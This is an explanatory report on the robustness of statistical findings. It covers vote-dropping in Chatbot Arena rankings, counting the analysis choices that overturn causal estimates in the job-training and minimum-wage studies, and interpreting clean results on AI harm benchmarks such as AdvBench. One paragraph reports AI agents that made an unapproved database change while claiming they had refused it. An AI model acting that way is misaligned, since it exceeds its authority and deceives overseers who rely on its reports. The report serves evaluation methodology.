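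### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. Each language model i gets a score θᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the data-dropping method to an archive of 57,477 of these votes. For each pair of models with one inside the top group and one outside it, they looked for votes whose removal would reverse the order, then refitted the whole ranking. Removing two votes (0.003%) made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place.

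In both votes, one of those GPT-4 versions had lost to a much lower-ranked model. One visitor had asked how to package Python code, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare the answers in each pair, and it picked the GPT-4 answer both times. The votes may have been careless, or the visitors may have had unusual tastes.

They ran the same check on other rankings, including one of basketball teams:

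| Ranking | Judge | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Public | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% |
| WebDev Arena | Public | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
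| MT-bench | Experts | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, was much more robust than those from the public arenas. Huang and colleagues think this is likely due to its questions and expert judges. The experts can't be the whole explanation, since the version judged by a language model was also more robust than any of the arenas. MT-bench also compares only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely.

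Close scores explain much of the fragility. When Huang and colleagues removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required 38 votes instead of 2. Removing the second- to fifth-placed models raised the number to 63, still only 0.1% of the archive.

Random deletions affected the rankings far less than targeted ones. In each of 100 trials, Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), and the leader stayed first in 77 of them. In every other ranking, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. Confidence intervals didn't remove the sensitivity to targeted deletions. Chatbot Arena also publishes a ranking that uses them to allow for statistical uncertainty, so several models can share a place. Dropping 29 votes (0.05%) changed which models shared first place.

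The two-vote result means that the archive gave almost no reason to prefer either of the two GPT-4 versions to the other, which a reader who saw only first and second place would not have known. It does not mean that Chatbot Arena's whole ranking was worthless.

### Why a failed search proves little

When the data-dropping method finds a reversal, the reversal is certain. The method uses approximate influence scores to choose which observations to drop, but then repeats the original analysis exactly without them. A smaller set may also be enough to reverse the conclusion, so the 92 votes for MT-bench are an upper limit on the number needed.

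Even when the method finds nothing, there may be a small set of observations whose removal would reverse the result. One reason is masking, in which influential observations hide each other's effect. For example, two identical extreme points might together tilt a regression line upwards. Dropping one barely moves the line because the other still pulls it up, so both get low influence scores. Dropping both could reverse the slope, but a method that adds up individual scores would miss this.

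Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested several search methods on linear regressions where dropping under 1% of the data was known to reverse the sign of an effect. Many of the methods missed the reversal, even in regressions with a single explanatory variable. The only method that passed every test drops the most influential observation, refits the regression, recalculates the influence of every remaining observation, and repeats. When two points mask each other's influence, removing the first reveals the influence of the second. The later study of chatbot rankings did not use this stepwise search, so it could have missed smaller sets of data whose removal would change the rankings.

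Passing those tests doesn't prove that a result is robust. A proof has to show that no small set of records would reverse the result if removed. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) describes a young field, robustness auditing, that attempts such proofs and also searches for reversals. Searching has become fast, and the method in *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) can handle millions of observations, usually in less time than it takes to fit the original model. The paper also warns that someone could use such a search to choose which records to remove to get the result they want.

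Counts of analysis choices have the same limitation whenever the analyst searches only some of the combinations. The analyst can try every combination if the list of choices is short, but can rarely try every subset of observations. An analyst can also run both kinds of count on the same data, as in the job-training study discussed next.

### Causes that nobody measured

Changing or dropping observations can't reveal a cause that is missing from the data. In an observational study, people who receive a treatment may already differ from those who don't, and several measures express how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to overturn the result. Rosenbaum bounds compare pairs of people who look alike in the data and give the factor by which their odds of treatment would have to differ before the finding could lose significance. VanderWeele and Ding's E-value is the smallest risk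 ratio that a hidden cause would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an observed risk ratio RR. It equals RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), so a doubled risk has an E-value of about 3.4. The same formula works for null results. If the observed ratio is 1, a hidden cause would need risk ratios of about 3.4 to conceal a true doubling. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value is the share of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome that a hidden cause would have to explain to bring a regression estimate to zero. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) notes that an applied study may need both these measures and data-dropping checks. Hidden causes of this kind matter less when a tester gives two AI systems the same prompts under the same conditions, but they can matter a great deal in studies of people who chose whether to use AI.

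## A job-training study: how many analysis choices must change

In *Minimum Specification Perturbation*, Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026) formally define the minimum change count for studies of cause and effect. They prove several results about the count and apply it to two famous economic datasets, one on job training and one on the minimum wage.

### Two ways to lose a finding

The analyst begins with a declared list, which sets out every analysis choice that is open to change and the options for each. Dang and colleagues write a specification of K choices as s = (s₁, …, s_K) and the baseline as s⁰. The distance between the two is

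c(s) = the number of choices k for which sₖ ≠ sₖ⁰.

Switching a choice from one option to any other adds one to the distance, however many options the choice has. The analyst leaves out combinations of options that make no sense.

The analyst also fixes the direction of the claim in advance, for example that a programme raises earnings, and calculates a confidence interval for every specification. A specification fails to support the claim if its interval contains zero, which is a null result, or lies wholly on the other side of zero, which is a significant effect in the opposite direction. Dang and colleagues report the smallest distance to each outcome as MSP_null and MSP_rev, which this report calls the null count and the reversal count. A count is infinite if no specification on the list gives that outcome. The minimum change count is the smaller of the two. A specification that attains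 a minimum is called a witness, and a critic can use it to see which choices to dispute.

Dang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented positive claim and two analysis choices: which covariates (background variables) to adjust for, and whether to estimate the effect by ordinary regression or by weighting people so that the two groups resemble each other.

| Covariates | Estimator | 95% interval | Changes from baseline |
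|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Regression | 100 to 600 | 0 |
| Full | Regression | −40 to 200 | 1 |
| Basic | Weighting | 80 to 500 | 1 |
| Full | Weighting | −300 to −30 | 2 |

Switching to the full covariates alone brings zero into the interval, so the null count is 1. A significant negative effect requires both changes, so the reversal count is 2, and the pair is (1, 2).

The null count can mislead without the reversal count because changing the analysis can turn a significantly positive estimate into a significantly negative one without ever producing an interval that contains zero. Dang and colleagues simulated 200 data sets with a weak positive effect, in which two covariates influenced both who received the treatment and how they fared. The list allowed the analyst to leave out either covariate. In 81.5% of the data sets, no specification had an interval containing zero, so the null count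 was infinite, and a reader who saw only that count would have thought these results were the most robust. They were some of the most fragile, because every one of those data sets had a specification with a significantly negative estimate.

### A programme that seemed to cut earnings

The job-training data come from the National Supported Work programme of the 1970s, which gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training and then helped them look for work. The programme admitted applicants at random, so those it turned away formed a control group. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used the data to test the methods economists rely on when they have no such group. When he replaced the control group with people from national surveys, the methods mostly failed to reproduce the experimental result.

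*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the four decades of work that followed. In the most widely used version of the data, 185 trained men earned on average $1,794 more in 1978 than the randomised controls. The usual replacement for those controls is a group of 15,922 men from the Current Population Survey. These men earned about $13,650 on average in 1975, before the training, compared with $1,530 for the trained men.

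Dang and colleagues combined the trained men with this survey group and declared four choices with two options each: regression or weighting, basic or full covariates, a linear or a nonlinear model, and whether to trim (drop) men who had no good counterpart in the other group. Trimming makes a difference only with weighting, so the 16 combinations reduce to 12 specifications. Their baseline was a linear regression with basic covariates and no trimming, which gives the claim that training lowered earnings by $3,807.

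| Specification | Changes | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | −$3,807 | −$4,933 to −$2,654 |
| Full covariates | 1 | $879 | −$280 to $2,077 |
| Full covariates, weighting and trimming | 3 | $2,036 | $278 to $3,396 |

The pair is therefore (1, 3). Eight of the 12 specifications support the claim that training cut earnings, three have intervals containing zero, and one is significantly positive. The experiment shows that the majority is wrong and that changing the covariates moves the estimate towards the right answer. Dang and colleagues make the same point in general terms. Only an argument about the study's design can settle whether the full covariates are the better option. If they are, a count of one reflects the correction of a bias.

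The full set adds four covariates, so they ran all 16 combinations to find out which ones mattered. Adding earnings from either 1974 or 1975 was enough to bring zero into the interval, but adding marital status, the lack of a high-school degree, or both was not. This is expected, because if a comparison ignores earlier earnings, a gap that existed before the training looks like an effect of it. To check whether adding any four variables might have had a similar effect, they shuffled the four covariates among the men 50 times, which removed the covariates' connection with training and earnings. The end of the interval nearest zero moved by at most $31, compared with $4,732 with the real covariates.

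Even the corrected analysis is hard to trust without the experiment, because a witness can be better than the baseline and still be wrong. Imbens and Xu found that many modern methods come close to $1,794 with these data. But when they applied the methods to earnings in 1975, before the training began, every method gave a large negative estimate, although the true effect must be zero. This suggests that the two groups differed in ways that the remaining covariates did not capture.

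### Why a longer list can only lower the count

The count depends on the declared list, so Dang and colleagues repeated the exercise with more options for the same four choices. They added a second form of weighting, a covariate set that includes products of pairs of variables, and several levels of trimming, which made 54 specifications. The null count stayed at one, but the reversal count fell from three to one, so the pair became (1, 1). Switching from the basic covariates to the full set with products gives an estimate of $1,205 and an interval from $37 to $2,418, so a single change now produces a significant gain.

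Adding analyses can never raise either count, as long as the baseline stays the same and every old specification keeps its result and its distance from the baseline. The old witness is then still on the longer list at the same distance, so the new specifications can only lower the count or leave it unchanged. If the longer list also redefines an old option, the counts could rise.

Adding more choices to the list cannot lower a count of one. The count would be zero only if the baseline analysis did not support the claim, and the analyst already knows that it does. A critic who finds one legitimate change that reverses the result therefore does not need to show that the list was complete.

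A higher count is less secure because someone may find a nearer witness among analyses that the list omitted. Dang and colleagues call a list complete out to distance r if it contains every specification of the longer list that is at most r changes from the baseline. If M is the count on the original list and M* the count on the longer one, then

min(M, r + 1) ≤ M* ≤ M.

The lower limit holds because any witness missing from the original list must be at least r + 1 changes away. Every list is complete out to distance 0 because it contains its own baseline. Without more information, the reversal count of three on the 12-specification list therefore guaranteed only that the count on a longer list would be between one and three, and it was one. Completeness out to distance 1 would have narrowed the range to two or three, and completeness out to distance 2 would have fixed the count at three.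 An infinite count on a list that is complete out to distance 2 means that any flip needs at least three changes, but a flip may still exist.

An analyst can check completeness for the listed choices by trying all their options, but this check doesn't cover choices that nobody thought to list. Adding a new choice normally creates an untested specification one change away from the baseline, so the guarantee shrinks back to distance 0, the baseline itself. A reversal that has already been found still stands when the list grows, but a finding that no reversal exists within a given number of changes remains provisional.

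Dang and colleagues tested how often a short list misleads by checking every shorter version of the 54-specification list that could be made by removing options, for each of four baselines. Lists of four specifications gave the correct minimum change count in 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the baseline. For one baseline, 58% of these four-specification lists wrongly showed no flip. Lists of 12 specifications were correct in 83% to 100% of cases, and all of them showed at least one flip. These percentages come from one data set, so they are a poor guide to how long a list should be in other studies.

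The counts depend on which choices are listed as well as how many. Dang and colleagues kept the basic set of covariates and varied the estimator, the form of the model and the trimming. None of the six specifications undermined the claim that training cut earnings, so both counts were infinite even though the claim had the wrong sign. The E-value, which measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the result, was 2.2 for every list of choices because it depends only on the baseline regression.

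A list can also contain options that don't belong. Dang and colleagues originally included a cubic model, but it produced estimated effects of $3.6 million and $5.1 million for men who typically earned a few thousand dollars a year. They withdrew it because the calculation was numerically unstable, and they report that the pair is (1, 1) with or without it. One specification they kept still gives an effect of $139,940. That estimate doesn't change the pair, but a similar breakdown one change from the baseline could easily have done so.

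### A flip caused by the order of the rows

Dang and colleagues also applied the count to a published workflow for the experimental data, which cover the 185 trained men and 260 randomised controls. The claim is now that training raised earnings. The workflow uses propensity scores, which use each man's background to estimate his probability of being in the trained group. The baseline analysis sorts the men into three groups by score, compares trained men with controls within each group, and combines the results. The estimated gain is $1,610, with an interval from $459 to $3,201.

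One of the declared alternatives is matching, which compares each trained man with the control whose score is closest to his. Making only this change reduces the estimated gain to $374 and widens the interval, which runs from −$1,121 to $4,138. The pair is (1, ∞), with matching as the witness. A reader might conclude that the result depends on whether one trusts matching.

The actual cause was how the program broke ties. For 108 of the 185 trained men, several controls were tied as the closest match, typically 21 of them. The program took whichever came first in the data, so it used only 59 of the 260 controls and placed 46% of the total weight on five of them. The comparison was about as precise as one with 17 equally weighted controls, while the baseline had the equivalent of 206.

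Dang and colleagues then divided the weight equally among all the tied controls. The estimate rose to $1,785, with an interval from $157 to $3,230, and matching again supported the claim. They also broke the ties at random 10,000 times, and 95% of the estimates fell between $1,317 and $2,241. The $374 estimate from the first-in-file rule is far below that range, so the file's order did not behave like a random one.

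Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Re: st: Pmatch2 and random* (2007), a mailing-list exchange among users of the statistics package Stata, quotes a matching program's warning that the sort order of the data could affect the results when scores are identical. The declared list had only one entry for matching, which hid the choice of how to break ties. The formal count is still one, because matching with the first-in-file rule remains on the list, but few people would defend that rule once they knew about it.

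The intervals for matching are also questionable because Dang and colleagues calculated them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and reruns the analysis on each. *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators* (Abadie and Imbens, 2008) showed that the standard bootstrap is in general not valid for matching, even in simple cases. This casts doubt on the judgement that the interval contains zero, but not on the fall in the estimate to $374.

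Dang and colleagues include this kind of tracing, from a witness to its cause, in their proposed method. Before seeing the results, the analyst records the kind of each choice, which determines the procedure. For an ordered choice, such as how much of the sample to trim, the analyst searches between the baseline and the witness for the level at which support first disappears. For nested covariate sets, the analyst looks for the smallest addition that causes the flip, as with earlier earnings. Estimators have no natural order, so the analyst compares in detail how they work. If several witnesses are equally near the baseline, the analyst keeps them all and notes whether they share any change.

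### How much of the count is chance

An interval may contain zero only because there is too little data, so Dang and colleagues distinguish the count in the sample from a true count. For a positive claim, the true count is the fewest changes needed to reach a specification whose estimate would be zero or negative even with unlimited data.

Ordinary 95% intervals make the sample count a lower confidence bound on the true count. In at least 95% of samples, the nearest specification whose true value is zero or negative has an interval whose lower end is no higher than that true value. The interval then fails to exclude zero, so the specification counts as a flip and the sample count cannot exceed the true count. Only this one interval has to be correct, and it is not chosen using the data, so no correction for the number of specifications is needed. The analyst must still fix the direction of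 the claim beforehand.

A sample count of four is therefore good evidence that overturning the claim takes at least four changes from the list, but a sample count of one is weak evidence about the true count because it implies only that the true count is at least one. The matching result, for example, had an interval nearly twice as wide as the baseline's, and it easily included the baseline estimate of $1,610, so much of the flip came from lost precision.

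To limit the true count from above as well, the analyst needs a simultaneous band, a set of wider intervals that all contain their true values together in 95% of samples. Dang and colleagues build it from bootstrap samples. For each bootstrap sample b they calculate

Z_b = max over s of |τ̂_b(s) − τ̂(s)| / se(s),

where τ̂(s) is the original estimate for specification s, τ̂_b(s) is the estimate from the bootstrap sample, and se(s) is the standard error. Z_b is thus the largest error, in standard errors, across the whole list. The value that Z_b exceeds in only 5% of the bootstrap samples replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. For the 12 specifications it is 3.16, and for the 54 it is 4.21, so a longer list makes every interval wider.

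The upper limit on the true count is the smallest distance to a specification whose entire band lies on the wrong side of zero for the claim. In the job-training data, with the claim that training cut earnings, no specification on either list qualifies, so the limits on the true count are one and infinity. The significant gain at three changes looked like a clear reversal, but its wider band includes zero. Finding a witness in a sample takes far less evidence than proving that the claim would fail with unlimited data, and the evidence here is only enough for the sample finding.

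### Three men's earnings and sixteen analyses

The experimental data also show that a result can withstand changes to the analysis but not to the data. Dang and colleagues declared another list of 16 specifications for the 185 trained men and their randomised controls, and all 16 supported the claim that training raised earnings. They then held the baseline fixed and adapted the Fragility Index to earnings, by counting how many trained men's earnings they had to set to zero before the interval contained zero. Starting with the highest earners, they needed to change three men's earnings, which were $60,308, $36,647 and $34,099 in a group where the average gain was under $2,000. When they chose the men at random, they typically needed to change 16.

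Simulated data also showed the opposite pattern, so neither count can substitute for the other. In one set-up, where leaving out a covariate seriously biased the estimate, a single changed choice was enough in 92.5% of the data sets, but removing significance typically took 38 changed outcomes.

None of the 16 specifications reversed the result, but the published workflow used the same men, and changing one choice reversed its result. The two exercises started from different baselines and offered different options, and the list of 16 included nothing like first-in-file matching. A reader could easily take "no flip in 16 specifications" as a claim about the programme, though it is true only of that list.

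### Jobs per restaurant or percentage growth

Dang and colleagues' other example is David Card and Alan Krueger's study of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, and neighbouring Pennsylvania, which did not. Employment in New Jersey appeared to rise relative to Pennsylvania, contrary to what many economists expected. Dang and colleagues test the claim that the minimum-wage increase raised employment.

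Dang and colleagues measured employment both as the number of jobs and as the logarithm of that number, which is close to measuring percentage growth. They ran the same eight specifications separately on each scale. On the scale of jobs, the baseline estimate was about 2.8 more jobs per restaurant and all eight intervals lay above zero, so both counts were infinite. On the logarithmic scale, the baseline interval contained zero, so the count was zero.

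If Dang and colleagues had treated the scale as one more analysis choice, the claim about jobs would have had a misleading count of one. Switching to logarithms changes the question as well as the method, because the average number of jobs per restaurant can rise without clear evidence of a rise in average percentage growth. They therefore calculate a separate count for each version of the question. This answers part of the objection that a multiverse mixes different questions, but only if the analyst recognises which choices change the question.

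The jobs result also held by a narrow margin. When Dang and colleagues used 4,000 bootstrap samples, the interval closest to zero started at 0.249. With 300 samples it started at −0.007, which would have made the null count finite instead of infinite.

They then ran every workable combination of the checks that Card and Krueger had published one at a time. In this version, the effect depends on how far each restaurant had to raise its wages to reach the new minimum. The baseline estimate is 14.9, with an interval from 3.0 to 27.5. Adding controls for region lowers the estimate to 12.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 25.8, which includes zero, so the null count is one. None of the 64 specifications reverses the claim.

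Here the estimate fell by only a fifth, while in the job-training data one change moved it from a loss of $3,807 to a gain of $879, yet both cases have a null count of one. The "robustness radius" from *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) would help distinguish the two cases. It is the smallest distance b for which the data cannot rule out that every alternative specification has a true value within b of the main one. The radius expresses disagreement in dollars or jobs and accounts for the correlation between estimates from the same data. It does not show how many choices an analyst would have to change, so there is a case for reporting it alongside the null count.

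### What one change is worth

Dang and colleagues count every choice as one change by default, and describe this as a convention, not a claim that all choices matter equally. An analyst can instead give each choice a weight and look for the flip with the lowest total. In the 54-specification list, counting a change of covariates as two raises both totals from one to two. If that change counts as four, the lowest-total way to get an interval containing zero is instead to combine the other form of weighting with 10% trimming, for a total of two. The lowest-total reversal still changes the covariates, for a total of four.

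Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the results can therefore make a finding look more robust. Dang and colleagues want analysts to set the weights in advance using outside criteria, such as the time or money a change would take. Equal weights are crude but leave less room for manipulation.

The baseline matters just as much. Dang and colleagues recalculated the pair using four of the 54 specifications as baselines. All four support the claim that training cut earnings, and all use the basic covariates and no trimming. The two forms of weighting differ in whether the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

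| Baseline | 95% interval | Null count | Reversal count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, linear | −$4,933 to −$2,654 | 1 | 1 |
| Regression, quadratic | −$5,017 to −$2,666 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescaled weighting, linear | −$9,120 to −$5,384 | 2 | 2 |
| Unscaled weighting, linear | −$11,191 to −$8,106 | 1 | 2 |

The rescaled weighting has the highest counts, although its interval is much further from the experimental gain of $1,794 than either regression's. A badly biased baseline can be harder to overturn simply because it starts far from zero. Dang and colleagues recommend reporting the pair for each defensible baseline and decline to name a count that would make a result robust.

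They also simulated the use of such a rule. They called a result robust if no single change removed support, and wanted the rule to accept true effects of 0.7 or more. The rule correctly rejected every data set with an effect of 0.3 and accepted every one with an effect of 1.5. But it also rejected every data set with an effect of 0.7, so it had no power at the smallest effect it was meant to detect. A simpler rule, which accepts a result if more than half of the specifications are significant in the claimed direction, performed identically. In these simulations, the count sorted results no more accurately than a simple percentage, but it had the advantage of identifying a witness.

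Power is low partly because the list allowed the analyst to leave out covariates that really did distort the comparison. A sound analysis of a real effect can fail the rule because changing one choice turns it into a worse analysis. Excluding such options from the list would help, but it would also give researchers an easy way to raise the count. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose a narrow list to make a result look robust, and they recommend publishing the list and the reasons for each option before running the analysis.

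Long lists of choices take a long time to search. With 20 choices of two options each, there are 1,048,576 specifications. An analyst can work outwards from the baseline, trying all single changes, then all pairs, and stop at the first flip. Only 211 specifications are within two changes of the baseline, so a flip that needs only one or two changes is quick to find. Proving that a result is robust takes much longer, because the analyst has to keep searching until a flip turns up or no specifications are left.

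Dang and colleagues designed the measure for claims of a positive or negative effect. If the baseline interval contains zero, as it did for Card and Krueger's data on the logarithmic scale, the count is zero by definition. Every report of no significant effect would therefore score zero, no matter how many changes it would take to produce a significant one.

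## A benchmark with no harmful outputs: what it takes to flip a null result

An analyst has to decide what would overturn a null result before counting the changes needed, and the answer depends on how the report worded the result. "The harm rate is below 1%" and "we found no significant difference" can describe the same test, but using fewer prompts makes the first claim harder to defend and the second easier.

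### One relabelled response in 520

Suppose a laboratory sends a chatbot 520 harmful requests, and a judge labels every response harmless. AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, is this size, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it to work out what a clean result can show. If the true harm rate is p and the responses are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^520. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

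(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%.

The laboratory can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the harm rate is below 0.75%. Now suppose it switches to a second judge, which labels one of the same 520 responses harmful. The upper limit becomes the rate at which the chance of at most one harmful response is 5%:

(1 − p)^520 + 520p(1 − p)^519 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.91%.

This is above 0.75%, so the claim fails and the minimum change count is one. The observed harm rate is only 0.19%, but the data no longer rule out rates above the limit.

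A clean result on 398 prompts would have been enough to support the claim, but the laboratory would have needed 631 prompts for it to survive one harmful label. Even a good judge could easily produce that label. If the second judge wrongly flags just one harmless response in 500, it will flag at least one of the 520 about 65% of the time. (The next section looks at how often real judge prompts disagree.)

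A new scorer can also find real harm that the old one missed. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested AI agents that could edit business databases. Agents from one model family made a change that required prior approval while stating that they had refused to make it. A judge that read only the transcripts would have labelled these runs safe, but Khurdi compared the database before and after and found the change.

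The type of interval is another analysis choice. The 0.57% figure is a one-sided limit, and the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/520), or 0.71%. Switching to the two-sided interval would flip a claim of "below 0.6%" but not a claim of "below 0.75%".

### A flip rule for each claim

Null results come in several forms, and each needs its own rule:

| Reported claim | Another specification flips it by giving | Effect of a smaller test |
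|---|---|---|
| No harmful output observed | At least one harmful output | Harder to flip |
| Harm rate below a limit | An interval whose upper end reaches the limit | Easier to flip |
| Difference within a fixed margin | An interval that extends beyond the margin | Easier to flip |
| No significant difference | A significant difference | Harder to flip |

A claim that the harm rate p is below a limit L is the same as a claim that the gap L − p is positive. So, as with the positive claims in the job-training study, the count is no higher than the true count, with 95% confidence.

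The laboratory can also make a stronger claim, that the harm rate is below the limit under every specification within one change of the baseline. Dang and colleagues show that this claim also needs no correction for the number of specifications, provided that the laboratory makes it only when every specification passes. However, this claim has lower power, because each added specification is another chance for a true claim to fail through bad luck.

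A claim of "no significant difference" has no such guarantee. It flips when another specification finds a significant difference, preferably in a direction the analyst chose beforehand, such as more harm from the new model. The count of changes needed to flip it may be too low, because chance can produce a significant difference when the models are equally safe, or too high, because a small test can miss a difference that exists.

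### Twenty chances of a false alarm

Suppose two models are equally harmful, and an auditor tries 20 specifications that each differ from the baseline in one choice. For each, the auditor runs a one-sided test for more harm from the new model, at the 2.5% level. If the 20 results are independent, the chance that none of them is significant is 0.975^20, or about 60%. The auditor therefore has about a 40% chance of finding at least one false positive and reporting that a single change reverses the null result, even though the null result is correct.

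Most alternative specifications reuse the same responses, so their results are far from independent. If all 20 always agreed, the chance of a false flip would be 2.5%. The chance can't exceed 50% (20 × 2.5%), whatever the dependence between results.

The auditor can find the actual chance by treating the whole search as a single test, as proposed in *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024). The method works like the joint test in the hurricane study, except that the auditor records the smallest p value from each shuffled data set. These values show how often chance alone gives a p value as small as the smallest one in the real data.

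Mandl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a study that linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy (p = 0.0034). The researchers had tested many foods, and critics who shuffled the babies' sexes found that a p value this small would turn up by chance about 28% of the time. Mandl and colleagues apply the same reasoning to 48 analyses of one dataset on oxygen levels during brain surgery. An auditor could compare two chatbots in the same way, by randomly swapping their responses to each prompt.

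This procedure can show that at least one specification has a real effect, but an auditor who is counting changes also needs to know which one. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (Vesely and Andreella, 2026) describes a method that gives each specification its own adjusted p value and handles grouped data, such as several responses to the same prompt. The analyst works out how much each group contributes to the apparent effect, then produces artificial results by reversing the sign of randomly chosen contributions, using the same reversals for every specification. To get the adjusted p values, the analyst compares each real result with the largest artificial result across all specifications.

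In simulations with 100 specifications and 20 to 40 groups, Vesely and Andreella's method kept the false alarm rate at about 5% or lower, while the standard comparison models often had much higher rates. The method needs a reasonable number of groups, which is easier to get with 520 prompts than with 20 agent tasks.

The simultaneous band from the job-training study is a similar check that uses intervals. It confirms a flip when a specification's whole band lies above zero. If it confirms none, a flip may still exist, because the band may be too wide to detect it. Dang and colleagues point out that adding specifications widens the band, which can undo the confirmation of a flip. Confirmation also rules out only chance. If a judge consistently mistakes one model's blunt style for harm, more data will confirm the flip without correcting the judge's error.

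### Tests too small to flip

With only three prompts per model, Fisher's exact test can't give a two-sided p value below 0.10, even if one model's responses are all harmful and the other's all harmless. No change of judge or definition could flip that null result, so the minimum number of such changes is infinite. With 50 prompts per model, five harmful responses against none still isn't significant (p = 0.056). If the new model gives harmful answers 10% of the time and the old one never does, a test with 50 prompts per model detects the difference only about 38% of the time.

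Public benchmarks are larger, but harm is often rarer. Kaur calculates that a test with 520 prompts per model has a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts per model. Most AdvBench comparisons of two such models would therefore find no significant difference, and many alternative specifications would give the same result simply because they have the same low power.

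Replication projects in science have had the same trouble. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) re-examined 15 effects in cancer biology that a large project had treated as null and tried to replicate. The project counted a replication as successful if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 met this standard. Pawel and colleagues point out that researchers can almost always meet it by making the repeat small enough. They applied an equivalence test with a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations, and only 4 of the 15 passed. In one pair that the project had counted as a success, both estimated effects were larger than the margin.

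A high count for "no significant difference" is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. A claim that the difference lies within a stated margin avoids this problem.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

An ordinary p value can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in its favour, as Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, reminds biologists. One of the alternatives Halsey recommends is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Kaur uses it to measure how strongly a clean benchmark favours an acceptable harm rate over one twice as high. If the higher rate is p and the lower one is p/2, the ratio for n clean responses is

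Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

With p = 1% and n = 520, Λ is about 0.073. A clean result is then about 14 times as probable under the lower rate, so it shifts the odds towards that rate by a factor of 14. The table gives these factors for 520 prompts, converted from Kaur's figures:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Clean result | One harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 towards the lower rate | 6.8 towards the lower rate |
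| 0.5% | 0.25% | 3.7 towards the lower rate | 1.8 towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 towards the lower rate | 1.5 towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 towards the lower rate | 1.95 towards the higher rate |

Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful response when the higher of the two harm rates being compared is fairly large, and weaker when it is small. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when that rate is about 0.13%. In the first two rows, however, both results favour the lower rate, which makes the comparison less striking. A model with a 1% harm rate should give about five harmful responses in 520, so seeing only one is mildly reassuring. That response still proves that the model can produce harmful output, a possibility no clean result can rule out.

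Relabelling a single response roughly halves the evidence for the lower rate in every row. At 1%, the evidence still favours the lower rate, although the relabelling reverses the claim of "below 0.75%". At 0.1%, the evidence now favours the higher rate.

The factor also depends on which two harm rates are compared. If a 1% rate is compared with a rate of zero, a result with no harmful outputs shifts the odds by a factor of about 186 instead of 14, so anyone who quotes such a factor should state both rates.

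### When no feasible benchmark is large enough

Kaur solves the same formula for the number of clean responses a laboratory needs. At a harm rate of 1%, 138 clean responses are enough to double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 are enough to multiply them by 10. A model whose true harm rate is 1% has less than a 5% chance of giving 299 responses without a harmful one. AdvBench is large enough for all three sample sizes.

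The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. By Kaur's rule, a clean result must shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 at 0.01%.

For very rare harms, the numbers become impractical. If a laboratory can run at most N independent prompts, a clean result can double the odds only when the higher rate is above roughly

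p_min ≈ 2 × ln 2 / N.

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the practical maximum, which gives a boundary of about 0.0014%, or one harmful response in 72,000. Kaur argues that below that rate, laboratories should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare, because nobody has good figures.

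The maximum of 100,000 prompts is an assumption, and laboratories that generate prompts automatically could probably exceed it. A million independent prompts would lower the boundary tenfold, but a million variations on a few hundred ideas would lower it far less because they aren't independent.

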